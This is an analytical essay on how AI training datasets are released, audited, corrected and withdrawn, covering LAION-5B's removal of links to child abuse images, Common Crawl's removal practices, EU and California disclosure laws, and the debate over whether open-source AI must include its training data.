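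The same idea could help find abuse images in private training data. A company could let a child protection organisation submit a list of hashes and learn which ones matched, without either side handing over pictures. The organisation would still have to trust that the company had searched all its data.

### Analysis inside a secure environment

An auditor often needs to run a new program over the whole dataset, which a search box doesn't allow. In the secure environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for the most dangerous pathogen data, approved users can do this by sending their programs to the data. OpenSAFELY in England and health databases in Wales and the United States already work this way.

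These databases follow the "Five Safes", a set of checks on the people, the projects, the data, the computing environment and the results. Users work on computers isolated from the internet and can install only approved software. Some operators also publish a log of every program run on the real data, so that outsiders can see what users are doing.

When a system lets users take data away, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for surges in downloads just before someone leaves a job, and planting fake records that no legitimate project would use. They also propose hidden marks for tracing leaks, but these do not yet reliably survive editing, and a thief might plant one to blame somebody else.

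Letting users work with the data only inside a controlled environment gives the publisher more control than any other form of release that allows real analysis, because a user whose account is closed keeps only approved results. The weak point is that a model trained in the environment may memorise some of the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar users from taking away models trained on the most hazardous material. Outsiders could then repeat an experiment and measure the result, but could not build on the model elsewhere.

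### Summaries that the law requires

Europe and California now require many AI developers to describe their training data, though not to release it. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is free and open source. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers have to name the largest public datasets they used and describe any data they licensed or got from users or other AI models. They must also list the web domains they scraped most heavily, generally the top 10% by amount of content, and explain how they tried to keep illegal material out.

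The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Apertus team has published a summary using the Commission's template, and states that it does not claim the document satisfies the law. The summary adds little to the team's more detailed spreadsheet. The template matters more for companies that publish nothing else.

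California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, how they cleaned it, and whether it includes copyrighted work or personal information. The law doesn't set a penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

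A summary can help outsiders trace a known problem. If every developer had named LAION-5B, Thiel would not have had to estimate how many models were trained on it. The European list of domains can also show website owners that a company scraped their sites. But people whose CVs ended up on Pinterest's servers would learn only that the company had scraped Pinterest. California's question about personal information is even less useful to them, because the answer for any large web dataset is yes.

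Outsiders also cannot directly check a summary against private data. A developer could truthfully describe its filter for abuse images without revealing that the filter missed thousands of them. Both laws apply to people who make AI models or systems, so someone who publishes only a dataset has no duty under either.

### The forms compared

| Form and example | Train on the same data | Audit the contents | Look up one's own data | Pass it on | Withdraw access |
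|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy (The Stack v3) | Yes | Yes, in full | Yes | Yes | Only from new users |
| Link list with hashes (LAION-5B) | Partly, with fewer files each year | The list in full, the pictures while they are online | Yes, by address or caption | Yes, and the pictures once downloaded | Not from people with a copy, though websites can delete pictures |
| Identifiers (The Stack v2) | Yes, with the archive's agreement | Single files freely, everything with an agreement | Yes | Identifiers freely, files under the archive's terms | The archive can refuse new users or stop serving a file |
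| Recipe (Apertus 1.5) | Yes, at great cost | Yes, after rebuilding | Yes, in the source datasets | Yes | No, but it fails if a source disappears |
| Gated download (Re-LAION-5B) | Same as for the form behind the gate | Same as for the form behind the gate | Only after passing the gate | Depends on the licence (Re-LAION-5B's allows it) | Stops further downloads only |
| Search or membership test (OLMoTrace, Data Portraits) | No | Only by asking about particular text | Yes | Only the answers, unless the publisher hands out the filter | Yes, if the publisher runs the tool |
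| Secure environment (OpenSAFELY) | Sometimes, but the model may have to stay inside | Yes, for approved users | Only through an approved user | Only checked results | Yes, at once |
| Published summary (EU template) | No | Only the developer's description | Website owners sometimes, individuals hardly ever | Yes | No |

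## Correcting or withdrawing a dataset after release

Harmful material often turns up in a dataset after thousands of people have downloaded it. The publisher can stop distributing the dataset, release a corrected version, or do both, as LAION did with LAION-5B. Neither step changes the copies people already have.

### LAION-5B's eight months offline

On 19 December 2023, LAION took down LAION-5B and every derived dataset it knew of and could reach. It told 404 Media that it was also withdrawing LAION-400M and planned to republish both once it was sure they were safe.

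LAION complained that it had learned of Thiel's report from Bloomberg a day before publication. Security researchers usually warn the owner of a faulty system before they tell the press, so that the owner can fix it first. LAION is right that an earlier warning would have helped. Thiel's team had been searching the dataset methodically since about September, and anyone could download it during that time. The team could have warned LAION without sharing any web addresses.

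But LAION already knew of the risk. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had told a researcher on Discord that LAION had tried to remove illegal images but there was "no guarantee" it had caught them all, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*.

LAION found the links by comparing lists of hashes from child protection organisations and from Thiel with the hashes it had computed earlier to guard against tampering, so its staff never had to open a suspect link or look at a picture.

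| Date in 2024 | Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Internet Watch Foundation | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | Internet Watch Foundation, longer list | 2.2 million | 18, including the earlier 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The two organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes between them. The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION counts 2,236 links, presumably because 625 matches were for links that had already matched another list.

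On 30 August 2024 LAION released two corrected versions of the dataset as Re-LAION-5B. It removed 65 million entries (1.1%) from one and 176 million (3.0%) from the other, which also leaves out most sexual content. The announced total of 5.53 billion entries is about 320 million below the original 5.85 billion, a larger drop than either removal accounts for. LAION doesn't explain the discrepancy.

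### How a correction can expose what it removes

If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 matching links, anyone with the old dataset could have compared it with the new one and obtained a short list of links to suspected abuse images. Publishing a corrected version always lets people who kept the old one find what changed.

LAION responded by hiding the matches among millions of other removals. About 1 in 29,000 removed entries was a match in the version with 65 million entries removed, and about 1 in 79,000 in the other version.

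LAION encourages people who still have data from the old list to clean it with the diff, deleting everything missing from the new list. They can do this without downloading the whole new dataset or learning which entries were the matches.

LAION calls this operation safe, which is a little too strong. The figure of 1 in 29,000 holds only for someone with no information that separates the matches from the harmless entries, so a publisher should disclose as little as possible about the matches. The protection also depends on the publisher never releasing a version in which only the matches are missing. LAION made such a version as a working step and kept it private.

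Hiding corrections also requires a large dataset. NudeNet has about 700,000 pictures, nearly 680 of them suspect. Hiding each suspect picture among 29,000 others would mean deleting almost 20 million pictures, far more than the dataset contains. The publisher of a small dataset can't hide corrections this way and should usually withdraw the dataset.

If the publisher of a large dataset handles removal requests one at a time and posts a new version after each, anyone can compare versions to find what each person wanted removed. It is better to collect requests and remove the material together with a lot of other material, as LAION did with the children's photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported. Removing a password this way is safe only if the service has already cancelled it, because comparing versions can still reveal it.

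### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on the links to potential abuse images known to its partners in July 2024, and says this "clearly refutes" claims that LAION-5B linked to many thousands of such images. The upper bound is defensible if it refers to links that still work. Some of the 2,236 were certainly dead. LAION suggests that about 1,228 were, which is the total minus the 1,008 that Thiel's partners validated. But some of those 1,228 may have been working links to images that nobody could judge.

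The second statement doesn't follow, because LAION matched only exact hashes, which miss altered copies and images that are on no list.

The lists from LAION's two partner organisations, 16.2 million hashes in all, matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. At least 1,089 links, nearly half, therefore came only from Thiel's much shorter list. Thiel had also used methods that can find images exact matching misses. Without his list, LAION's "upper bound" would have been about half as high. However, not all of Thiel's hashes were of confirmed abuse images, so some of the extra links may have been harmless.

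At least 1,400 of the 3,114 hashes on Thiel's list matched nothing in LAION's records. LAION doesn't say what they were, but Thiel had flagged a similar number of entries in the dataset, 3,226. If the list covered mostly the same images, many of the files had probably changed since LAION hashed them, and exact matching missed more than 40% of the list.

Exact matching found 2,236 links, but the true number of abuse images in LAION-5B could well be higher. Thiel's guess of two to five times his own count is still possible. The corrected dataset is probably cleaner than this makes it sound, because the millions of other removals likely took out some abuse images that weren't on any list.

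### Derived datasets and trained models

Taking down a dataset stops future downloads from the publisher's site, and sometimes from other hosts that cooperate, but it does not change what people have already built with the data.

Some developers switch to the corrected version. *MONET* dropped images that were missing from Re-LAION-5B, and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a new dataset derived from Re-LAION-5B. Older derived datasets are harder to trace. LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of images that a model rated as attractive, helped train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), companies have also used the rating model to choose images for their internal datasets, which outsiders can't check for old links.

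Models trained on images from LAION-5B don't all deserve the same concern. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) warns that PLIP, a model for pathology images, may have learned from abuse images because its developers used 32,000 pictures from LAION-5B without rigorous filtering. If those pictures had been a random sample, the chance that any of them was among the 2,236 suspected abuse images would be about 1 in 80, and choosing pathology images should make it much smaller. But a hospital that wanted to rule this out would need to know which 32,000 images PLIP's developers used.

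Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a far more serious case, because offenders had used it. In December 2023 Thiel told Fortune that legitimate platforms could stop offering such models for download. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the New York company Runway did not remove the model from Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the corrected dataset. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available.

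Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. That explanation gave people who had the model no reason to delete it, or to stop using the thousands of models that others had built on it. Thiel praised LAION's corrections but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

Withdrawing a model can also prompt people to copy it. After the model-sharing site Civitai announced in 2025 that it would ban models made to imitate real people, its users organised on Discord to save them. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face. Announcing a removal well in advance is fair to honest users, but it also gives everyone else time to make copies.

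American law probably doesn't require anyone to delete a model trained on images of child sexual abuse. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, argues that a model's parameters likely don't count as a "visual depiction" of abuse, even if the model can reproduce pictures it was trained on. Gupta wants Congress to change this, and wants every AI organisation to search its servers for affected datasets and the models trained on them, which organisations can do now without a new law.

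### Withdrawn datasets that researchers still use

Researchers have measured what happens after a withdrawal most carefully for face datasets. In April 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs from the web, and academics withdrew DukeMTMC, surveillance footage recorded at Duke University. Both had drawn criticism for including people without their consent.

Papers continued to use MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, or derivatives of them, after the datasets were withdrawn in 2019. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. In that sample, 54 papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives, which suggests totals of roughly 270 and 370 for that year. Peng and colleagues regard their counts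 as minimums because they knew of no systematic way to find every derived dataset.

After Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, the original dataset was still available from the Internet Archive and from Academic Torrents, a service researchers use to share large files directly between their computers. Somebody had put it on Academic Torrents less than two months after the withdrawal. At least 20 online code projects also offered models trained on it.

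Deleting the original DukeMTMC dataset worked, but it made little difference to the dataset's use. Although one study found no remaining copy of the original, more papers in its sample used the dataset, because researchers had moved to its derivatives. According to a blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, 135 papers used DukeMTMC or its derivatives, at least 116 of them through a derived dataset.

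Researchers kept using the data partly because nobody clearly asked them to stop. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over". When it took down the website, it also removed the licence, which banned redistribution, so newcomers could no longer read the terms there. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) examined six datasets whose creators had withdrawn or partly removed them. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a set of small pictures with some offensive labels, publicly asked people not to use the dataset and to delete their copies.

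Even that request had limited effect, since Tiny Images also stayed in circulation. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular test sets drawn from it, remained available. A clear notice at least gives reviewers and employers a basis for objecting when someone uses the data, though they still have to act on it.

Scientific publishing has the same problem with retracted papers and has been working on it for longer. According to *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), about 12,229 retracted papers are in peS2o, a public training dataset of scientific articles. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction. The notices are on the journals' pages and aren't copied along with the text. In a separate check of 400 retracted papers, other researchers had cited 53% at least a year after retraction.

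### What Common Crawl means by removal

Common Crawl's archives are the source of most large text datasets, so deleting a page from them would at least keep it out of datasets built from them later. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), explains that the organisation stores pages in archive files that it can't edit after publication without breaking their integrity. When a website owner asks it to remove pages, Common Crawl leaves their addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to the old copies through its public search tools and indexes.

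He was responding to an investigation by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic, published the same day. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Reisner found large numbers of articles still in the archives after their publishers had asked for removal. The files' modification dates suggested that Common Crawl had altered none of them since 2016. Its lawyer had told the Danish Rights Alliance in December 2024 that it had removed about 50% of the alliance's articles, and other publishers had heard figures of 50%, then 70%, then 80%. Skrenta did not tell Reisner where those percentages came from.

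Percentages of deleted content are hard to reconcile with files that nobody can edit. The percentages may refer to pages hidden from the search tools, but a publisher would not understand "removed" that way. At least one publisher searched Common Crawl's website, saw "no captures" and concluded that its articles were gone. Reisner found the same misleading result for more than 1,000 other domains. Skrenta answers that the search tools were never meant to confirm removal for legal purposes. That may be true, but Common Crawl could easily have told the publishers so.

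Common Crawl could remove unwanted pages by replacing each affected file with a new copy that omits them, so "can't" is also too strong. Doing this across petabytes would be expensive, and researchers could no longer repeat earlier work on exactly the same files. An organisation with a small team may reasonably decide not to remove every newspaper article, but it should remove a page with somebody's medical records.

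The dispute continues. In November 2025 the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing more than two million news articles at its request (Piracy Monitor, *Netherlands*). Given what Skrenta wrote that month, this may have meant hiding the articles rather than deleting them. In April 2026 a trade association wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, urging it to honour removal requests (Bloomberg, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) describes a legal demand that another publishers' association had sent by June. That association's lawyers say Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then later blamed the cost of technical problems for its failure to do so.

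Hiding a page from the search tools does little about harmful material, because someone who scans the archive for passwords, as Leon did, can download the files without using the index.

Common Crawl has also tried passing requests on to people who build datasets from its archives. In September 2025 it published a registry of every legal opt-out it had received (Common Crawl, 2025). It told a British government consultation that whoever trains on the data, rather than the archive, should apply the opt-outs. This could work well for newspapers, because the next version of FineWeb could leave out every site on the registry. It can't work for abuse images, passports or live passwords, because a public list of where to find them would do more harm than leaving them in the data unlisted.

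### A recall procedure

The steps below are for a maintainer who has already stopped distribution and reported any abuse images. The early steps are much easier if the maintainer prepared for them before release by numbering each version, recording a hash and source address for every item, and keeping a list of people who downloaded the data.

1. **Take down everything that shares the material.** Include older versions, samples, subsets and any models trained on the data that could reproduce it. Ask hosting sites to disable copies that other people have uploaded. Do all this at once, without announcing it in advance.
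2. **Leave a notice where the dataset was.** Give the date, the affected versions, the kind of material, and whether users should delete their copies or wait for a way to clean them. State whether the warning covers derived datasets too. Keep the licence on the page, and leave out addresses, row numbers and anything else that would help someone find the items. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends putting the notice in the same place as the download, since people who find the dataset through an old paper will go there first.
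3. **Write to people who have the data.** Start with the makers of derived datasets and models, because each of them can reach many more users. The makers of *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked videos, plan to record every recipient, notify them when a participant withdraws and require them by contract to delete that person's data. A maintainer with no list of recipients can post the notice on the forums and hosting sites where users are likely to see it.
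4. **Search the whole dataset again.** The reported items are seldom the only ones. For abuse images, use lists from more than one organisation, and ask a partner that can lawfully do so to run perceptual hashes as well as exact ones. For passwords, ask the companies that issued them to cancel them.
5. **Decide whether to correct the dataset or withdraw it for good.** Correct it only if the removals can be hidden among many others. Withdraw a small dataset, or one made largely of the kind of material that caused the trouble. Luccioni and colleagues recommend an appeal process, which makes sense for disputed cases such as a news photograph, but nobody should be able to appeal the removal of an abuse image.
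6. **Release the correction under a new version number.** Make all the removals in one release and never publish the intermediate files. Explain how holders of the old version can clean their copies, and state what the search could not have found. If the old data must survive for research on models trained on it, keep it where approved researchers can study it without taking copies, unless it contains abuse images.
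7. **Check whether people have stopped using the old version.** Search hosting sites, torrents and new papers after a few months, and again after a year. Write to the authors of papers that still use it and to the conferences that accepted them. Conferences could make this easier by asking authors to name the exact version they used and rejecting papers that rely on a withdrawn one.

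## Weighing the benefits of open data against the harm of copies

Filters always miss something, so anyone who publishes a web dataset in full also distributes some harmful material. Whether full release is worthwhile depends on what the data lets outsiders do that they otherwise couldn't, and on how much harm an extra copy does when the original is already online.

### What outsiders gain from full release

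LAION argues that publishing a dataset is both the safest and the most useful approach, because anyone can inspect it and report problems. The audits of LAION-5B and CommonPool support this, since neither audit team needed the publisher's permission. Hong and colleagues add that fixing one widely used dataset may do more good than dealing separately with every model trained on it.

Anyone could have inspected NudeNet from June 2019, but the abuse images in it came to light only in 2025, after hundreds of academic works had cited or relied on it. LAION-5B was online for 21 months before Thiel's report. Thiel told Hendrix that the person who gave his team its first lead had already tried and failed to get anyone to act on it.

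These delays show that datasets need to be scanned before release, even when anyone can inspect them afterward. Lloyd Richardson, director of technology at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), calls the presence of known abuse images in such datasets "largely preventable". The delays are a weaker argument for keeping datasets private. If NudeNet had been private, far fewer people would have had copies, but outsiders would probably never have found the images. C3P recommends that distributors give users a way to report illegal content and that university ethics boards ask where training data comes from. Either measure might have shortened the six-year delay without restricting access to the dataset.

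Full release also lets other researchers repeat and extend experiments. LAION points out that they can't do this with models such as Llama and Mistral, whose developers publish the parameters but not the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study of Olmo, a language model from AI2, in which researchers added new information to the training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot it. O'Brien and colleagues also needed an actual dataset for their filtering experiment, and a description of the data would not have been enough for either study.

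LAION's claim that its datasets make research "fully reproducible" is too strong for anyone starting now, because their links stop working over time. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample of CommonPool in April 2025, two years after its release, 21.4% of the links failed. Repeating an experiment rarely requires the harmful items anyway. O'Brien and colleagues deleted 8% of their main dataset with little effect on their models' general ability, so deleting a few thousand abuse images or passports from billions of items should hardly change a result. Reproducibility is therefore a good reason to publish a dataset, but not to leave known harmful material in it.

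Supporters also say that open data lets small groups compete with large companies. A university team can train on FineWeb without crawling the web itself. However, large companies can use the same data, and several built image generators on parts of LAION's datasets. Small groups also lack the computing power for large training runs. Open data probably helps small groups do research and train modest models more than it helps them compete with large companies.

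The last argument for release is that closed developers scrape the same web and nobody can check what they collect. Amazon's 4,376 confirmed abuse images suggest the problem is real. But an image in a company's private dataset stays with that company, which can delete it, while an image in a public dataset reaches everyone who downloads it. The secrecy of closed developers is a reason to audit them, but it does not make open publishers any less responsible for what they distribute.

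Blaming only open publishers could make things worse by giving developers good reason to publish less. Thiel expected people to treat his findings as a problem with open-source models, although he could make them only because LAION was open about its data. He told Hendrix that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with better safety measures but less information about their training.

### What an extra copy adds

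Hong and colleagues object that a web dataset preserves material after its owner has taken it down. In their sample, 0.4% of the images came from a single website that now asks visitors to log in, which would be about 50 million images across all of CommonPool. Nobody can tell whether the login was there when the crawler visited. Either way, people who downloaded the images earlier still have them, and anyone can still get the captions and image addresses from the dataset.

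Pages disappear for many reasons. Of the failed downloads, 35.4% were dead links and 19.0% were refusals. A dead link often means only that someone stopped paying for a website, and historians and journalists value archives because they keep what others delete. A dataset publisher therefore can't reasonably treat every broken link as a request for removal, but it can treat a login page or a deleted identity document as a sign that the owner doesn't want strangers to have the material.

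Gathering material in one place also makes it easier to find. Thiel's team narrowed its search using the scores that LAION's classifier had given each image, and someone looking for illegal pictures could have done the same. The scores also helped LAION choose what to remove from the corrected version. A publisher can get most of the benefit of such scores by deleting the worst items before release, whereas LAION first released those items with a warning.

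Hong and colleagues also worry that one dataset is used to train many models, since a person who finds their picture in it can't trace them all. The same reuse means that one audit can fix many models, but only if it happens before they are trained.

Most people who downloaded NudeNet presumably never opened the abuse images in it. Unopened copies can still harm victims, who cannot know which copies strangers have opened. Someone may also open those copies later. None of the supporters of open data discussed here argue for keeping such images in datasets. They disagree with their critics about releasing datasets that may still contain a few after careful filtering.

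### Material that is already on the web

Publishers often answer these objections by saying that the material was already public. This is a good answer for an encyclopaedia article about smallpox. Thousands of sites copy the article and any search engine can find it, so another copy doesn't change who can read it or how long it stays available.

The argument that the material is already online is weak for abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that many of the links in LAION-5B led to large, ordinary platforms. Many of these platforms check pictures only at upload, so a picture can survive if someone posted it before the checks began or before a child protection organisation added it to a list. Thiel thinks platforms should scan their old content. Doing so would remove the originals but not the copies people made through the dataset.

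Much personal data is public but hard to find. Anyone with the address can read a CV on an obscure website, but few people have the address. When a dataset includes the CV with a searchable caption, far more people can find it, and deleting the original no longer helps much. The argument that a release does no harm because the material is already public therefore works only when the dataset doesn't make the material easier to find or keep it available for longer.

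### Whether a trusted auditor would be enough

If the main benefit of openness is that outsiders can find problems, a publisher could keep the data private and let a trusted auditor check it. Trusted auditors already check for abuse images this way, since few organisations may lawfully look at a suspected picture. C3P's staff would need access to the data, but it would not have to be public.

An auditor would be less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for. Human Rights Watch searched LAION-5B for photographs of Brazilian children, and Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool for CVs. An auditor working from a standard list of checks in 2023 might have checked the data against hash lists, run a nudity detector, and missed both. Outsiders with different interests look for different problems, and a single auditor would have to anticipate them all.

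An audit also wouldn't let anyone repeat an experiment unless the auditor ran other people's programs on the data. The secure environments that health researchers use make this possible, at some cost. Thiel said that some researchers still need to study how the material in LAION-5B affected Stable Diffusion 1.5 and need a safer way to do it. A secure environment would suit that work once the abuse images were removed.

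Much would also depend on who chose and paid the auditor. Bloomfield and colleagues, writing about pathogen data, want a neutral arbiter who is neither hostile to scientists nor one of their funders. They point to the NIH's committees for genetic data, which can take months to decide on a request and whose refusals are hard to appeal. An auditor with the same faults would frustrate honest researchers, and one that depended on the company's fees might overlook too much.

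An independent audit would be a large improvement for datasets that are now entirely private, and Thiel wants closed developers to make their data auditable. For datasets that are already open, replacing public access with an audit would be a large loss. LAION suggests a shared arrangement that would help with both kinds of dataset by giving hash lists to researchers who compile datasets from the web, so that part of the audit could happen before release.

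### Whether "open source AI" must include the data

The debate over releasing data is also about which models can be called open source, a label developers want because it has a good reputation. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. Under this definition, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. Developers must release the parameters and the training code. They don't have to release the data, but they must describe it in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

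*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative's page of answers to common questions, divides training data into four classes.

- **Open data** is data that anyone may copy, change and pass on. Developers must share it.
- **Public data** is data that others can inspect for as long as it stays online. Developers must say where to find it.
- **Obtainable data** is data that others can get, perhaps for a fee. Developers must say where to get it.
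- **Unshareable data** is data that developers can't pass on for reasons they can explain, such as patient records. They must describe it closely enough that, for example, a hospital could build a similar dataset from its own records.

OSI's definition of open-source AI allows training data that can't be shared, because OSI wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine. OSI adds that laws may let developers train on data without letting them redistribute it, and that material in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. Bdeir of Mozilla made the same point to Tech Brew (2024), asking how developers could share data they may have no right to distribute. EleutherAI, which publishes its own training data, endorsed the definition. In Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*, EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, called it a necessary step.

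Critics think OSI's definition of open source AI concedes too much by allowing secret training data. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argues that this makes no sense because a neural network's training data is its source code. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objects that the public can't reproduce a system without its training set. Kühn says OSI refused to require the data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. AI2's OLMo models might have come close, since AI2 publishes their training data and they passed OSI's own trial of the definition.

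OSI replies that developers usually modify a finished model without going back to its training data, so they don't need the data to change it. This is true of some changes. Further training is enough to change a model's writing style, for example. But someone who wants a model that never learned from abuse images, or from papers on dangerous viruses, needs the data to remove them and train again. Schneier's comparison with source code is therefore most convincing for the changes that matter most to safety.

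The unshareable class fits harmful material badly because OSI's classes depend mainly on what developers may legally share, not on the effects of sharing. A passport scan that a crawler copied from an open website looks like public data, so under the definition a developer should say where to find it. Doing the same for an abuse image would mean publishing its address, which OSI surely didn't intend. Experimental data on a dangerous virus may be legal to share. A developer could call it unshareable for safety reasons, and a generous reader would accept that, but the definition doesn't mention safety.

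*Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on OSI's forum, proposes a compromise in which developers may use public data even if it has no open licence. It mocks the idea that Common Crawl is too "toxic" for open-source AI when Amazon hosts it free of charge. Amazon's hosting is a fair reply to worries about copyright, but it doesn't mean the archive is free of harmful material. Leon found nearly 12,000 working credentials in one month's crawl.

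A better compromise would require developers to publish their training data except what they removed as illegal or dangerous, and to describe those removals by type, number and method. Outsiders could then retrain nearly the same model. Developers who can't share patient records would still lose the open source label. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) would consider that too strict, and it is right that a rule with no exceptions for medicine would exclude useful work.

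The dispute has changed little. In April 2025 a member of Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, proposed declaring that models released without their training data do not meet the project's guidelines for free software (*General Resolution*, 2025). Eight members supported putting it to a vote, but the proposer withdrew it because the community was not ready to decide, according to *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025). Two early critics told FOSS Force (2025) that they hadn't changed their minds. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, said companies still mislabel their models. Amanda Brock of OpenUK would rather define openness separately for data, software and model parameters.

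The G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness in May 2026, with contributions from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), according to *Open source in the AI age*, a forum discussion. OSI had planned to update its own definition by the end of 2026, according to Joomla Community Magazine. In November, OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced that the organization had held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future, so a new version this year looks unlikely.

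### Four cases

A publisher can decide more easily about particular items than about openness in general. For each item, the publisher can ask whether releasing it adds harm, whether anyone can undo that harm, and whether an auditor needs the item itself to check the publisher's work.

| | Does release add harm? | Can anyone undo it? | Does an audit need the content? | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
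| Known abuse image | Yes, with every copy | No | No, matching hashes is enough | None |
| Passport scan | Yes, it becomes easier to find and lasts longer | Partly | Yes, but only a small team for a short time | Leave it out and release the rest |
| Live access key | Yes, until someone cancels it | Yes | No, its format and a test are enough | Full release once masked or cancelled |
| New pathogen data | Possibly a great deal | No | Yes | Secure environment for the riskiest, full release for most |

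No release should include known abuse images or links to them, even if the download is gated. The publisher can report how many images it removed, which lists it used and when, and an organisation such as C3P can check the result.

People can reasonably disagree about whether to release the rest of the dataset. Suppose a publisher has 100 million web images, and abuse images are as common among them as the ones Thiel's partners validated in LAION-5B. The dataset would start with about 17 abuse images. A scan that caught 90% would leave about two, plus any that the validated count missed. Someone who thinks no research justifies publishing even two such images would never release a web image dataset, while someone else might release one after also deleting sexual content, which should remove most of the remaining abuse images. We should expect far more abuse images in a collection of nude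 pictures, so the case for releasing one is much weaker.

A made-up passport is as useful for research as a scan of a real one, so the scans can be left out without losing research value. Auditors do need to see real documents, because Hong and colleagues could tell genuine CVs from fakes only by looking up the applicants. But they replaced the personal details in the examples they published, which gave readers the evidence without exposing anyone again.

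It is harder to decide how much other personal data to treat the same way. Few people would defend publishing a stranger's payment card details or want to delete every news story that names someone, but people may disagree about CVs and family photographs. A publisher who thinks people never expected their CVs and photographs to be used this way will remove them and accept the loss of some harmless pages. One who thinks that posting a CV online invites strangers to read it will keep them and offer a search tool and a way to request removal. A publisher who keeps them should at least test how many people the removal service reaches.

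Live access keys are the easiest harmful material to handle, because the companies that issued them can cancel them. Once the publisher has masked the keys or had them cancelled, it can release the text in full.

The remaining disagreement is about timing. Not everyone acts quickly on a warning, so a publisher who releases unmasked text a month after the warning will probably still expose some working keys. Some researchers would rather keep the text exactly as the crawler found it, which is defensible once the keys no longer work.

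New pathogen data is the hardest case because scientists can't check a laboratory's measurements without seeing them, and nobody can withdraw them after release. The secure environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for the riskiest measurements would let scientists check them without taking copies.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these controls could even make it safer to release biology models openly, because the data needed to retrain them for dangerous purposes would be hard to get. This would work only for unpublished measurements, since Maiwald and colleagues used public data to cheaply restore the capabilities that filtering had removed from protein models.

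A virologist could reasonably object that the controls would certainly delay research, especially at small laboratories and those in countries without a suitable environment for working with the data, while their benefit is uncertain. The controls also do little if scientists in another country publish the same measurements freely. These objections become much stronger if models can learn most of what a virus does from its genetic sequence alone. If they can't, a few years of restricted access would be a small sacrifice for keeping the most dangerous measurements from people who want to use them for harm.
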